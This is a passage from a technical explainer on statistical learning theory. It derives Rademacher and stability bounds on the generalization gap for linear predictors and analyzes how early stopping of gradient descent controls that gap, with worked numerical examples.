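Rad_n(F_B) ≤ (B/√n) √(E‖x‖²),

where E‖x‖² is the squared length of the mean input plus the sum of the feature variances. For d independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, it is d. If the variances fall off quickly enough, however, their sum can stay small however many features there are. This inequality bounds the average worst gap for a loss with finite G. The confidence term would need a separate argument, since the losses are no longer bounded.

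### Other limits on the weights

The Euclidean norm is one of several ways to limit the weights. The L1 norm is the sum of their absolute values. If it is at most B₁, the supremum of w·u is B₁ times the largest absolute entry of u, because the best choice is to put all the weight on that one feature. If no feature exceeds R_∞ in absolute value, each entry of u is a random sum of typical size at most R_∞√n. Taking the largest of d such sums, with either sign, costs a logarithmic factor:

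Rad_S ≤ B₁R_∞ √(2 ln(2d) / n).

The factor √(2 ln(2d)) is 3.9 for 1,000 features and 5.4 for a million. Sonoda and colleagues also verified this bound in Lean.

Awasthi and colleagues show with an extreme example that the logarithm is sometimes necessary. They take 2ⁿ features whose values on the n training inputs cover every pattern of plus and minus signs. Whatever the random signs are, some feature matches them perfectly, so the complexity is B₁ for every n. If all features are identical, all entries of u are equal and the logarithm disappears.

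The L1 limit gives a better bound when few features matter. Suppose there are 1,000 features with values ±1 and 10,000 examples. For a predictor that puts a weight of 1 on a single feature, both norms are 1. The Euclidean bound on the complexity is √1,000/100 = 0.32, and the L1 bound is 0.039. If the predictor instead spreads its weight evenly over all features and keeps a Euclidean norm of 1, its L1 norm is √1,000, or about 32. The Euclidean bound is still 0.32, but the L1 bound rises to 1.2.

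Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari (2008), in *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*, derive both bounds from one theorem. They limit the weights through a function Ψ(w) with minimum 0, and require Ψ(w) ≤ A². The function must be strongly convex: midway between two weight vectors, Ψ must lie below the average of its two end values by at least s/8 times their squared distance, for some fixed s > 0. If R limits the inputs in the dual norm (the one that makes w·x at most the norm of w times that of x), then

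Rad_n ≤ AR √(2 / (sn)).

For the squared Euclidean norm, s = 2 and A = B, so the bound is again BR/√n. The proof replaces Cauchy–Schwarz with the Fenchel–Young inequality, which bounds w·u by Ψ(w) plus the convex conjugate of Ψ at u. Strong convexity limits how fast the conjugate can grow as signed inputs are added. The conjugate's first-order changes average to zero, as the cross terms do in the Euclidean case, and its second-order changes add up to a term proportional to R²/(sn). Choosing the best scale for u then balances the two parts of the bound.

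Other choices of Ψ give other limits on the weights. For a limit B on the L_q norm, (Σⱼ |wⱼ|^q)^(1/q), with q above 1 and at most 2, the bound is BR√((p − 1)/n), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For q = 1.1, p is 11 and the factor √(p − 1) is 3.2. This factor tends to infinity as q approaches 1, so the L1 limit needs a different function. Kakade and colleagues use relative entropy, which measures how far the distribution of weight over features departs from a prior guess. For non-negative weights that sum to B₁ and have relative entropy at most E, the bound is B₁R_∞√(2E/n). With a uniform guess, E is at most ln d, or ln(2d) if a negated copy of each feature is added to allow negative weights. With a good prior guess, E can be much smaller, and the bound no longer depends on the number of features.

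According to Kakade and colleagues, the covering arguments that earlier work had applied to L1 penalties would give a bound that shrinks only as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of examples. Halving that bound would take sixteen times as many examples, compared with four times as many for a bound that shrinks as n^(−1/2).

Awasthi and colleagues later improved the constants for q between 1 and 2. For p = 10, the factor falls from 3 to 1.98, and the expression for the input lengths also becomes smaller. They also cover q above 2, where the complexity can depend heavily on the number of features, d. If the only constraint is that each weight is at most B in absolute value, and all features are ±1, the complexity is between Bd/√(2n) and Bd/√n. This constraint is weak in high dimensions because it allows weight vectors of Euclidean length B√d.

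### When the norm is known only after training

The theorem holds for a B fixed before the sample is drawn. It does not cover the common mistake of training a predictor and then using its measured weight norm as B. The samples on which the inequality fails may differ from one B to another, so choosing B from the sample can raise the probability of failure above δ.

The repair is to prove the bound for many values of B at once. Sutherland's notes describe a grid that doubles at each step, for example B₁ = 1, B₂ = 2, B₃ = 4 and so on (from here on, a subscript gives the position in the grid). The k-th value gets a share 6δ/(π²k²) of the permitted failure probability. The shares add up to δ, because the sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6. By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ the inequality holds for every value in the grid. After training, we can therefore use the smallest grid value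 that is at least as large as ‖w‖. For logistic loss, this gives

expected loss − training loss ≤ 2B_kR/√n + B_kR √(ln(π²k²/(6δ)) / (2n)).

The correction loosens the bound because rounding up to the grid can nearly double the norm, and the smaller share of δ increases the confidence term. The increase in the confidence term grows very slowly with ‖w‖, since k is below 2 + log₂‖w‖ for norms above 1 and enters only through its logarithm.

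Suppose training ends with a weight norm of 5, again with R = 1, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence. The grid value is 8, the fourth in the list. The norm term is 0.16 and the confidence term is 0.14, so the corrected bound is 0.30, compared with 0.16 if 5 had been the limit from the start. About two thirds of the increase comes from rounding 5 up to 8. A finer grid reduces that part. If each value is 1.1 times the previous one, 5 rounds up to 5.05, the eighteenth value, and the bound is 0.21. The finer grid gives each value a smaller share of δ, but here that raises the bound by less than the reduced rounding lowers it.

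For very large norms, the extra logarithm adds little to the bound. In the doubling grid, raising the norm from 1,000 to a million multiplies the bound by about a thousand, as it would for limits fixed in advance, and the smaller share of δ increases the confidence term by only 7 or 8%. Kakade and colleagues use a similar union bound to make a classification bound hold for all margins at once, which also adds a logarithm of a logarithm.

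No correction is needed if training enforces a limit on the norm chosen beforehand, for example by shortening w to length B whenever it gets longer. Plain gradient descent has no such step, and the norm it reaches depends on the data and the training time.

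## Why does the gap widen as gradient descent continues?

With squared loss, gradient descent from w = 0 moves steadily towards the least-squares fit, fitting both the true pattern and the random errors in the training labels. New labels have different random errors, so fitting the old ones lowers the training loss but doesn't help on new data. For fixed inputs, the average gap is proportional to the amount of fitting done so far, so it grows from the first step. The best time to stop also depends on how quickly the training loss is still falling.

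### Fitting one direction at a time

The calculation uses the sample covariance matrix of the inputs, computed without subtracting the mean, C = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ. Its eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … are orthogonal, and the eigenvalue s_j is the average squared component of the training inputs along v_j. A direction is strong if its eigenvalue is large and weak if it is small.

Let w_j be the component of w along v_j, and ŵ_j the value that minimises the training loss. In these coordinates, a gradient step on the squared loss is

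w_j ← w_j + η s_j (ŵ_j − w_j).

Each step covers a fraction ηs_j of the remaining distance to ŵ_j, whatever happens in the other directions. Starting from zero, k small steps with total training time t = ηk give

w_j = (1 − (1 − ηs_j)^k) ŵ_j ≈ (1 − exp(−s_j t)) ŵ_j.

The exponential form is exact for gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, which Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019) study in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*. Ordinary steps come close to it. With s_j = 1 and η = 0.1, ten steps leave 0.349 of the distance, compared with exp(−1) = 0.368 for gradient flow. Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024), in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*, give an exact formula for any sequence of step sizes. The remaining fraction is the product of 1 − ηs_j over all steps, using each step's own η.

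By time t, gradient descent has fitted a fraction f_j = 1 − exp(−s_j t) of direction j. This fraction reaches one half at t = 0.69/s_j, which is 0.69 for s_j = 1 and 69 for s_j = 0.01. If s_j = 0, no training input has a component along v_j, so the weight in that direction stays at zero.

The squared weight norm is Σ_j f_j² ŵ_j². Every fitted fraction f_j rises with time, so the norm never falls on any sample, and neither does the norm term of the Rademacher bound when evaluated at the current norm. For squared loss, the term grows faster than the norm because G also rises. Hoang and colleagues avoid this extra factor in their stopping rule by using the absolute error, whose slope is at most 1 in magnitude.

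### The gap for fixed inputs

A rising bound doesn't prove that the gap widens, so we need to calculate the gap. Suppose the labels follow yᵢ = θ·xᵢ + εᵢ, where θ is the true weight vector and the errors εᵢ are independent with mean zero and variance σ². We first assume that the new examples have the same n inputs as the training examples but freshly drawn errors, which statisticians call the fixed-X setting. From here on, the training loss and expected loss are mean squared errors without the factor ½. Gradient descent still uses the factor, so training time means the same as before.

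Let mᵢ = θ·xᵢ be the true mean of label i, ŷᵢ the fitted score and ε′ᵢ the error in the new label. The difference between the new squared error and the training one is

(mᵢ + ε′ᵢ − ŷᵢ)² − (mᵢ + εᵢ − ŷᵢ)² = ε′ᵢ² − εᵢ² − 2(ε′ᵢ − εᵢ)(ŷᵢ − mᵢ).

The squared errors cancel on average. The new error ε′ᵢ is independent of the fitted score, so its product with ŷᵢ − mᵢ averages to zero. But the old error εᵢ helped to determine the fitted score, and this leaves

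average gap = (2/n) Σᵢ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ).

In *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) call this Efron's optimism theorem and note that it holds for any fitting procedure. The covariance measures how strongly each label pulls its own prediction towards itself.

For gradient descent, the fitted scores are a linear function of the labels, ŷ = Sy, so Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) = σ²Sᵢᵢ. The diagonal entries of S add up to the sum of its eigenvalues, which are the fitted fractions f_j. The average gap is therefore

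(2σ²/n) Σ_j (1 − exp(−s_j t)).

This is an instance of a general rule for linear smoothers, which are methods whose predictions are linear in the labels. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017) give the rule in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*.

The sum of the fitted fractions is the predictor's degrees of freedom, roughly the number of weights fitted so far. As training continues, it rises from 0 to p, the number of directions with s_j > 0, so the average gap rises from 0 to 2σ²p/n. Patil and colleagues explain that, unlike Rademacher complexity, this measure depends on the training procedure that produced the predictor.

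The gap formula doesn't contain θ. If the labels have no noise, the gap stays at zero throughout training, but the bound rises because the norm of the learned weights grows from zero to that of the true weights (or of the part of them that lies in the span of the training inputs).

The gap grows at a rate of (2σ²/n) Σ_j s_j exp(−s_j t), which is highest at the start of training and falls from then on. So the gap doesn't start to grow, or grow faster, when training passes the best stopping point. Within any one direction, gradient descent fits signal and noise at the same speed, and the noise it fits late is the noise in weak directions. This qualifies the common view that gradient descent learns real patterns first and chance patterns later.

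All of this holds on average over the label errors. In a single sample, the gap at t = 0 is usually slightly positive or negative, because the training labels may be a little larger or smaller than typical. Fitting a direction can narrow the gap if the noise in that direction opposes a stronger signal.

### Bias, variance and the best stopping time

The expected loss depends on the signal as well as the noise. The least-squares value ŵ_j equals the true coefficient θ_j plus an error with mean zero and variance σ²/(ns_j). Multiplying ŵ_j by f_j leaves a fraction exp(−s_j t) of the signal unlearnt and copies a fraction f_j of the error. For fixed inputs, a squared error in w_j counts s_j times in the loss, so the average expected loss is

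σ² + Σ_j [ s_jθ_j² exp(−2s_j t) + (σ²/n)(1 − exp(−s_j t))² ].

The first term in the brackets is the squared bias, the loss from signal not yet learnt, and it falls with time. The second is the variance, the loss from fitted noise, and it rises. Ali and colleagues derive the same two terms for the error in the weights, where the factor s_j is missing. Subtracting the gap gives the average training loss,

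σ²(n − p)/n + Σ_j (s_jθ_j² + σ²/n) exp(−2s_j t).

We can now compare how fast the gap grows with how fast the training loss falls. In direction j, the gap grows at the rate (2σ²/n) s_j exp(−s_j t), while the training loss falls at the rate 2s_j (s_jθ_j² + σ²/n) exp(−2s_j t). The second rate contains the square of the exponential, so it decays twice as fast. With any signal in the direction, the training loss falls faster than the gap grows at first, and later it falls more slowly. The two rates are equal at

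t_j* = (1/s_j) ln(1 + n s_j θ_j²/σ²),

which is the best stopping time for direction j on its own.

*High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky, 2020) derives this formula with the average squared coefficient in place of θ_j². The paper sums the loss over examples instead of averaging it, so its eigenvalues are larger by a factor of n and its training times are shorter by the same factor.

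If a direction contains no signal, its best stopping time is zero, and any training along it does harm on average. For a weak signal, with n s_j θ_j² much smaller than σ², the formula reduces to about nθ_j²/σ², whatever s_j is. For a strong signal, the best stopping time grows only logarithmically with the number of examples. With s_j = θ_j = σ² = 1, it is 2.4 for 10 examples, 4.6 for 100 and 6.9 for 1,000. In any direction with signal, the best stopping time is later when the data have less noise or there are more examples.

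Ordinary gradient descent uses one stopping time for all directions, so the time with the lowest expected loss must lie between the smallest and the largest t_j*. After the largest, every direction adds more to the gap than it takes off the training loss, so the expected loss rises for the rest of training. With fixed inputs and noisy labels, some finite stopping time therefore always gives a lower expected loss than training to convergence.

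Sonthalia and colleagues prove a version of this for new inputs from any distribution. Their result is averaged over true weight vectors whose entries are independent, with mean zero and equal variance. It requires step sizes that are small enough but add up to infinity, as constant steps do. The sum must be infinite because rapidly shrinking steps limit the total training time. For example, steps of size η/k² add up to only 1.64η, so the weights may stop changing before they fit much noise, and stopping earlier may then bring no benefit.

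### A worked example with two directions

Take n = 10 examples, noise variance σ² = 1 and two directions with s = (1, 0.01). The true weights are θ = (1, 0), so all the signal is in the strong direction and the weak one has only noise. The formulas give these averages:

| Training time | Expected loss | Training loss | Gap | Root-mean-square norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
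| 1 | 1.18 | 1.05 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| 2.4 | 1.09 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 1.14 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 2.26 |
| no limit | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 3.33 |

The best stopping time is ln 11 ≈ 2.4 for the strong direction and zero for the weak one. The expected loss is lowest at about 2.4, because the weight along the weak direction has barely changed by then.

At t = 1, the training loss is falling by 0.30 per unit of time and the gap is growing by 0.08, so the predictor is still improving on new labels. At the stopping point, t = 2.4, both rates are 0.020. The gap is already close to half its final size by then, and its growth has slowed to a tenth of its initial rate of 0.20. The expected loss rises after this point because the fall in training loss has slowed even more than the growth of the gap. At t = 10, the gap is growing by 0.0018 per unit of time and the training loss is falling by 0.0016.

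Training to the end instead of stopping at 2.4 raises expected loss by 0.11. About 0.10 of this comes from fitting noise in the weak direction, and only 0.01 from completing the fit in the strong one. Early stopping helps mostly because training has barely changed the predictor in the weak direction by that point.

The weight norm grows faster than the gap. Fully fitting the noise in a direction adds σ²/(ns_j) to the average squared norm, which is 0.1 for the strong direction and 10 for the weak one, but it adds 2σ²/n = 0.2 to the gap for either direction. Between t = 2.4 and the end of training, the root-mean-square norm grows by a factor of 3.5, while the gap only doubles. If we take the root-mean-square norm as the limit B, the bound on the complexity of linear scores rises from 0.30 to 1.06. The bound therefore rises along with the gap, but is a poor guide to how much the gap grows.

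The training loss never falls below 0.80 because two weights can reproduce only two of the ten independent patterns of label errors. The other eight stay in the training residuals and do not affect any prediction. Litman and Guo (2026) extend this analysis to neural networks in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*. They replace the sample covariance with a matrix that records how changes to the network's parameters move its outputs on the training examples together. Label noise in directions that training cannot move does not affect predictions for new inputs, but noise in directions that training fits can harm them. They also express the expected gap as the average influence of each training example on its own prediction, much like the covariance formula for linear predictors.

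Setting θ = (0, 10) moves the signal to the weak direction and keeps its contribution to the loss the same. The gap at every training time is also unchanged, because its formula doesn't contain θ. But the best stopping time rises from 2.4 to 240.

The expected loss no longer follows a U-shape either. It starts at 2.00, dips very slightly, and rises to 2.04 by t = 2.4, because by then gradient descent has fitted most of the noise in the strong direction and hardly any of the signal in the weak one. It then falls to 1.19 at t = 240 and ends at 1.20. Stopping when the expected loss first rises would end training almost immediately, leaving a tiny gap but a predictor barely better than the initial one. Stopping at the best time lowers the expected loss by only about 0.01 compared with full training.

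### When the inputs are new as well

In most applications, new examples have new inputs, and the training inputs are themselves a random sample. Let r_j be the average squared component of new inputs along v_j, whereas s_j is the average for the training inputs. Subtracting the training loss from the expected loss that Ali and colleagues derive for new inputs shows that the noise now contributes

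(σ²/n) Σ_j [ 2f_j + (r_j/s_j − 1) f_j² ]

to the average gap. If r_j = s_j in every direction, this is the earlier formula. If the training inputs vary less along a direction than new inputs do, an error in that weight does more damage on new data than on the training data.

Suppose that in the two-direction example, new inputs have an average squared component of 0.02 along the weak direction, twice the value in the sample. The final gap then rises from 0.40 to 0.50, and the final expected loss from 1.20 to 1.30. At t = 2.4, both change by less than 0.0001, because gradient descent has fitted only 2% of the weak direction.

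These mismatches become severe when the number of features is close to the number of examples. Advani and colleagues study many independent Gaussian features of equal variance. With twice as many examples as features, the smallest sample eigenvalue is about a twelfth of the true variance, and with equal numbers it can be arbitrarily close to zero. Noise in these weak sample directions increases prediction error most, although for fixed inputs every direction eventually adds the same amount of variance. The weak directions are also the slowest to fit, so early stopping helps most when the numbers of features and examples are close. In simulations with 300 features, the training and expected losses closely followed the exact formulas.

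For Gaussian inputs, a linear true rule and p < n − 1 features, Rosset and Tibshirani give the average gap at the end of training exactly:

(σ²p/n) (2 + (p + 1)/(n − p − 1)).

With σ² = 1, this is 0.49 for 10 examples and two features, compared with 0.40 for fixed inputs. For 100 examples and 50 features, it is 1.52, compared with 1.00. They also prove that, for any input distribution, the average expected loss of a full least-squares fit is at least as high on new inputs as on the training inputs with new labels. In their simulations with long-tailed inputs, the extra variance was considerably larger than the Gaussian formula predicts.

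Early in training, new inputs reduce the variance instead of increasing it. The weights have then moved mainly along strong sample directions, which look strong partly because the training inputs happen to vary more along them than new inputs do. Errors in those weights therefore affect predictions slightly less on new data. Rosset and Tibshirani find the same reversal in ridge regression with a heavy norm penalty. This reduction doesn't prevent the gap from growing at the start, because it is proportional to t² for small t, while the main noise term is proportional to t.

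Random inputs also add to the gap, even without label noise. Gradient descent learns a direction more slowly if the training inputs happen to vary little along it. New inputs typically vary more along that direction, so the signal not yet learnt there causes more error on them than on the training inputs. If the training set is a single example, whose input is 1 or 2 with equal probability and whose label equals its input, the gap averaged over the two possible training sets is 0 at t = 0, 0.35 at t = 0.2 and 0.10 at t = 1. The gap returns to zero in the limit, where the weight is exactly right. Because this part of the gap widens and then closes, further training can narrow the total gap when there is little label noise.

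With at least as many features as examples, training to the end can fit every label exactly, which makes the training loss zero. If new labels are then drawn at the same inputs, each differs from the old label by the difference between two independent errors of variance σ², so the final gap is 2σ². Patil and colleagues point out that this fixed-input gap is the same for every predictor that interpolates, however well or badly it does on new inputs. If an interpolating predictor's expected loss on new inputs approaches σ², the lowest possible value, its gap on those inputs also approaches σ², half the fixed-input value.

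## How does stopping early keep the gap small?

Stopping early keeps the weights close to their starting point and limits how far any one training example can move them. Each of these limits gives a bound on the gap. We could calculate the weights exactly at every training time for squared loss, but logistic loss has no exact formula for them, so we need an inequality that holds for any smooth convex loss.

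### The comparison inequality

Write L̂(w) for the training loss of w, and let w_t be the weights at training time t, starting from zero. For any other weight vector u,

L̂(w_t) + ‖w_t − u‖²/(2t) ≤ L̂(u) + ‖u‖²/(2t).

We can choose u freely. It could be the true weight vector, a short vector with a low expected loss, or zero.

The training loss must be convex and β-smooth, meaning its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. The step size η must be at most 1/β. For squared loss, β is the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix, which is at most R². For logistic loss, β is at most R²/4, because the second derivative of the loss never exceeds ¼.

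The proof starts with a single step from w to w⁺ = w − ηg, where g is the gradient of the training loss at w. Smoothness and the small step size guarantee a minimum amount of progress:

L̂(w⁺) ≤ L̂(w) − (η/2)‖g‖².

Next, we expand the squared distance to u after the step:

‖w⁺ − u‖² = ‖w − u‖² − 2η g·(w − u) + η²‖g‖².

A convex function lies above its tangents, so −g·(w − u) is at most L̂(u) − L̂(w). By the first inequality, η²‖g‖² is at most 2η(L̂(w) − L̂(w⁺)). Substituting both, L̂(w) cancels:

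‖w⁺ − u‖² ≤ ‖w − u‖² + 2η(L̂(u) − L̂(w⁺)).

Now add this up over all steps from w = 0. The training loss never rises, so we can replace its value at each step with the final one, L̂(w_t), which is the lowest. The step sizes add up to t, which gives

‖w_t − u‖² ≤ ‖u‖² + 2t(L̂(u) − L̂(w_t)),

and dividing by 2t gives the comparison inequality.

This is close to a textbook argument. Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, point out that the standard convergence proof for gradient descent sets u to a minimiser of the training loss and drops the term ‖w_t − u‖². If we keep that term and leave u free, the proof also bounds the weights.

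### Two limits on the weight norm

Setting u = 0 gives ‖w_t‖² ≤ 2t(L̂(0) − L̂(w_t)). If the loss is never negative, it follows that

‖w_t‖ ≤ √(2t L̂(0)).

For logistic loss, L̂(0) is ln 2 on every sample, so with η = 1 the norm is at most 1.18√t, or 11.8 at t = 100. The bound is lower if the training loss has not fallen far, for example 6.2 if the loss is still 0.5 at t = 100. Adding up the lengths of the steps gives a much weaker bound. Each step has length at most GR, so the norm is at most GRt, which is 100 at t = 100 for G = R = 1.

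The other limit doesn't involve t. As long as the training loss of w_t is no lower than that of u, the last term in the proof is zero or negative, so ‖w_t − u‖ ≤ ‖u‖. The weights then lie in a ball centred on u whose surface passes through the origin. The point of this ball farthest from the origin is 2u, so

‖w_t‖ ≤ 2‖u‖.

If the training loss has a minimiser, we can choose it as u, and the limit holds throughout training. However, a minimiser that fits label noise in weak directions can be very long. A shorter u gives a tighter limit, but that limit holds only until the training loss falls below that of u.

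### A guarantee against any fixed predictor

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) combines the 2‖u‖ limit with a Rademacher bound. The vector u is fixed before the sample is drawn, and training stops at the first step where the training loss is no higher than u's. One step earlier the loss was still higher, so the norm was at most 2‖u‖. The last step adds at most ηGR, so the final norm is at most B = 2‖u‖ + ηGR. Because B does not depend on the sample, the Rademacher bound applies without the correction needed for a norm measured after training.

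For logistic loss and inputs of length at most R, the argument has three steps:

- The expected loss of w_t exceeds its training loss by at most 2BR/√n plus a confidence term, by the Rademacher bound.
- The training loss of w_t is at most that of u, by the choice of stopping time.
- The training loss of u exceeds its expected loss by at most a confidence term, by Hoeffding's inequality, because u is fixed.

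If we allow each of the two probabilistic statements to fail with probability δ/2, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected loss of w_t − expected loss of u ≤ 2BR/√n + (B + ‖u‖) R √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

Let ‖u‖ = 2.5, R = 1, η = 0.1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. Then B = 5.1, and the two terms on the right-hand side are each about 0.10, with an unrounded sum of about 0.21. If we instead minimised the training loss among all weight vectors of norm at most 2.5, the excess-loss bound from the section on weight norm would be 0.12. Early stopping thus gives a guarantee of the same order without enforcing a limit on the norm.

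The stopping time is hard to choose in practice because the rule uses the training loss of u, and choosing a u that is short and has a low expected loss requires knowing the distribution. Wu and colleagues therefore treat their result as a guarantee for an optimally tuned stopping time, not as a practical algorithm.

### Fixing the stopping time in advance

If we choose t before seeing the data, the comparison inequality still limits the training loss:

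L̂(w_t) ≤ L̂(u) + ‖u‖²/(2t).

The 2‖u‖ limit may no longer hold, because the training loss may have fallen below that of u. The √t limit does hold, and the Rademacher bound then limits the average gap to 2GR√(2L̂(0)t/n). For logistic loss with R = 1, the average excess of the expected loss over that of u is therefore at most

‖u‖²/(2t) + 2.35√(t/n).

The first term falls with t and the second rises. Their sum is lowest at a training time of order n^(1/3), where it is of order n^(−1/3). In *Generalization Properties and Implicit Regularization for Multiple Passes SGM*, Lin, Camoriano and Rosasco (2016) find the same rate for stochastic gradient descent, which uses one randomly chosen example per step. Their proof covers non-smooth losses. They note that the Rademacher part is not sharp and suggest improving it would need better estimates of the norm.

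The n^(−1/3) rate comes from treating the weights as if they could be anywhere in a ball of radius 1.18√t. Paik and colleagues avoid this in the fixed-X setting, where only the labels are new. For logistic loss with labels coded as 0 and 1, let εᵢ be the difference between label i and its mean. Apart from terms that do not depend on the weights w, the gap is then the linear function a·w, where a = (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢxᵢ.

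By the comparison inequality, the excess of the expected loss over that of u is then at most

a·(w_t − u) − ‖w_t − u‖²/(2t) + ‖u‖²/(2t).

Moving away from u can increase the first term, but the second term offsets this once the distance is large. Whatever w_t is, the first two terms add up to at most t‖a‖²/2. If the label variance is at most σ², the average of ‖a‖² is at most σ²R²/n, so the average excess is at most

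σ²R²t/(2n) + ‖u‖²/(2t).

The best t is now of order √n, and the bound is σR‖u‖/√n. A 0/1 label has σ ≤ ½, so the bound is at most 0.0125 for ‖u‖ = 2.5, R = 1 and n = 10,000. The stopping time, which is t = 500 in this example, depends on ‖u‖ but not on the training loss of u. The argument does not require the labels to follow a logistic model.

### Stability

For new inputs, the gap is no longer a linear function of the weights. We can still bound it by limiting how much the weights would change if one training example were different, which is called algorithmic stability. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) proves such a bound for stochastic gradient descent, and nearly the same proof works when every step uses all the examples.

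If replacing any one training example changes the trained predictor's loss on any input and label by at most ε, then the average gap is at most ε. If we replace training example i with a fresh one and retrain, the new predictor was not trained on the original example i, so its average loss on that example equals the average expected loss. The original predictor's loss on the same example is part of the training loss. The average gap is therefore the average increase in the loss on an example when we replace it in the training set and retrain.

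To find ε, run gradient descent on two samples that differ in one example. Both runs start at zero. In each step, the n − 1 shared examples cannot push the two weight vectors further apart, provided the loss is convex and smooth and η is at most 2/β. For squared loss, for instance, the shared part of the step multiplies the difference along each eigenvector by a number between −1 and 1. The remaining example has weight 1/n in the training loss and contributes at most ηGR/n to each step, so it can separate the two runs by at most 2ηGR/n. By training time t, they are at most 2GRt/n apart. A change of this size in the weights changes a score by at most R times as much, and a loss by at most GR times as much. Hence

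average gap ≤ 2G²R²t/n.

In stochastic gradient descent, each step has only a 1/n probability of using the differing example, but a step that uses it can move the runs apart by up to 2ηGR. The average separation is therefore the same as in full-batch gradient descent. Hardt and colleagues also show that using the average of the weights over all steps, instead of the final weights, roughly halves the bound.

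The table compares the two bounds on the average gap for logistic loss with R = 1 and n = 10,000. The last column shows how much higher the training loss can be than that of a u with norm 2.5.

| Training time | Limit on the norm | Gap bound from the norm | Gap bound from stability | Possible excess in training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.024 | 0.0002 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 0.074 | 0.002 | 0.31 |
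| 100 | 11.8 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.031 |
| 1,000 | 37 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.003 |

At t = 100, the stability bound is about a twelfth of the norm bound. Both bounds are useful only if t is small relative to n. The norm bound exceeds 0.69, the logistic loss of w = 0, after t = 0.087n, and the stability bound exceeds it after t = 0.35n.

Adding the last column to either gap bound gives an upper bound on the average excess over u. The lowest total is 0.23 with the norm bound, at t = 41, and 0.05 with the stability bound, at t = 125. These totals shrink like n^(−1/3) and n^(−1/2) respectively, so a sample a hundred times larger would divide the first by 4.6 and the second by 10. Lin and colleagues also use stability to obtain the n^(−1/2) rate for smooth losses, up to a logarithmic factor and provided a best predictor exists.

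The stability bound covers only the average over samples, but unlike the norm bound it depends on what gradient descent actually does.

In general, the stability bound can't be improved by more than a factor of 2. In the earlier example with coin-flip labels and the loss −y(w·x), suppose the input is a single feature that always equals 1. If ȳ is the average training label, gradient descent gives w_t = tȳ. The gap is then tȳ², which averages t/n, half the stability bound of 2t/n.

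*All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Burla and Livni, 2026) discusses one-dimensional examples with a gap of this order. In these examples, overfitting begins once the norm reaches about √n, where the losses can be arbitrarily large. Burla and Livni take this as a sign that learning without a limit on the weights is ill-posed, rather than as a weakness of gradient descent.

For squared loss, neither general bound is very useful. If R = 1 and the labels lie between −1 and 1, the norm is at most √t and G is at most √t + 1. At t = 100 and n = 10,000, the norm bound is 2.2 and the stability bound is 2.4, even though w = 0 has a loss of at most 0.5. The exact formula for fixed inputs gives a far smaller gap. Since 1 − exp(−s_j t) is at most s_j t, and the eigenvalues s_j add up to the mean squared input length, the average gap in the loss with the factor ½ is at most σ²R²t/n,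 which is 0.01 for σ = 1. This bound has the same form as the stability bound, but with the noise variance in place of 2G². The exact gap also levels off once gradient descent has fitted every direction, whereas the stability bound keeps rising.

### Losses that are not smooth

Some common losses have corners. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y w·x), is zero when y w·x is at least 1 and rises linearly as y w·x falls below 1. The absolute error has a corner where the score w·x equals the label. The slope jumps at a corner, so a step can overshoot and raise the training loss, and the proof of the comparison inequality no longer applies. A similar inequality still holds for the average of the weights over all steps, with an extra term proportional to the step size.

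Corners in the loss affect stability more, because two nearly identical weight vectors on either side of a corner can be updated quite differently. Over k steps of size η, the difference between two runs can grow to order η√k, in addition to the earlier term of order ηk/n. The steps must be tiny to keep this extra term small, so the stability argument requires about n² steps to reach a rate of n^(−1/2), or 100 million steps for 10,000 examples.

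Amir, Livni and Srebro (2022), in *Thinking Outside the Ball*, show that about n training steps are enough for linear predictors. Their proof again uses Rademacher complexity, but for a different set of predictors.

They first show what goes wrong with a ball around the origin. Suppose we choose a step size and a number of steps that must work for every convex loss with slope at most 1, and bound the gap by the norm divided by √n. The best possible guarantee is then of order n^(−1/4). Two losses with a single weight w are enough to prove this:

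- If the loss is w itself, gradient descent moves the weight to −t. When t is at least n^(1/4), the norm divided by √n is at least n^(−1/4), and averaging the weights over the steps only halves it.
- If the loss is w/n^(1/4), the weight moves much more slowly. When t is below n^(1/4), the averaged weight is still more than halfway from the best value in the unit ball, −1, so the training loss is too high by at least about half of n^(−1/4).

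Neither loss depends on the example, so the training loss equals the expected loss and the gap is zero. The weight may move far, but it follows the same path on every sample. These losses also fall below zero without limit, so the √t limit on the norm does not hold. For losses that are never negative, the origin-centred argument still gives the n^(−1/3) rate of Lin and colleagues.

### Why the centre of the ball matters

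The Rademacher complexity of a ball of weight vectors depends on the ball's radius but not on its centre. If we add a fixed vector v to every w in the ball, the signed sum of scores changes by (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ(v·xᵢ). This change is the same for every w, so it doesn't affect which w fits the signs best, and it averages to zero over the signs. A ball of radius K around v therefore has complexity at most KR/√n, however long v is.

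The centre must be fixed before the sample is drawn, but it need not be known. Amir and colleagues use the weights v_t that gradient descent would reach at step t on the expected loss, with the same step size. These weights depend on the distribution and on t, but not on the sample.

The actual weights w_t stay near v_t for two reasons. Since v_t doesn't depend on the sample, the training gradient at v_t is an average of n independent vectors, and typically differs from the expected gradient by at most about GR/√n. The gradients at w_t and v_t can differ by much more. But convexity means that the difference between the training gradients at these two points never pulls them further apart, except for overshooting at corners. The proof in *Thinking Outside the Ball* shows that, after k steps, the average distance is at most

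4GR(t/√n + η√k).

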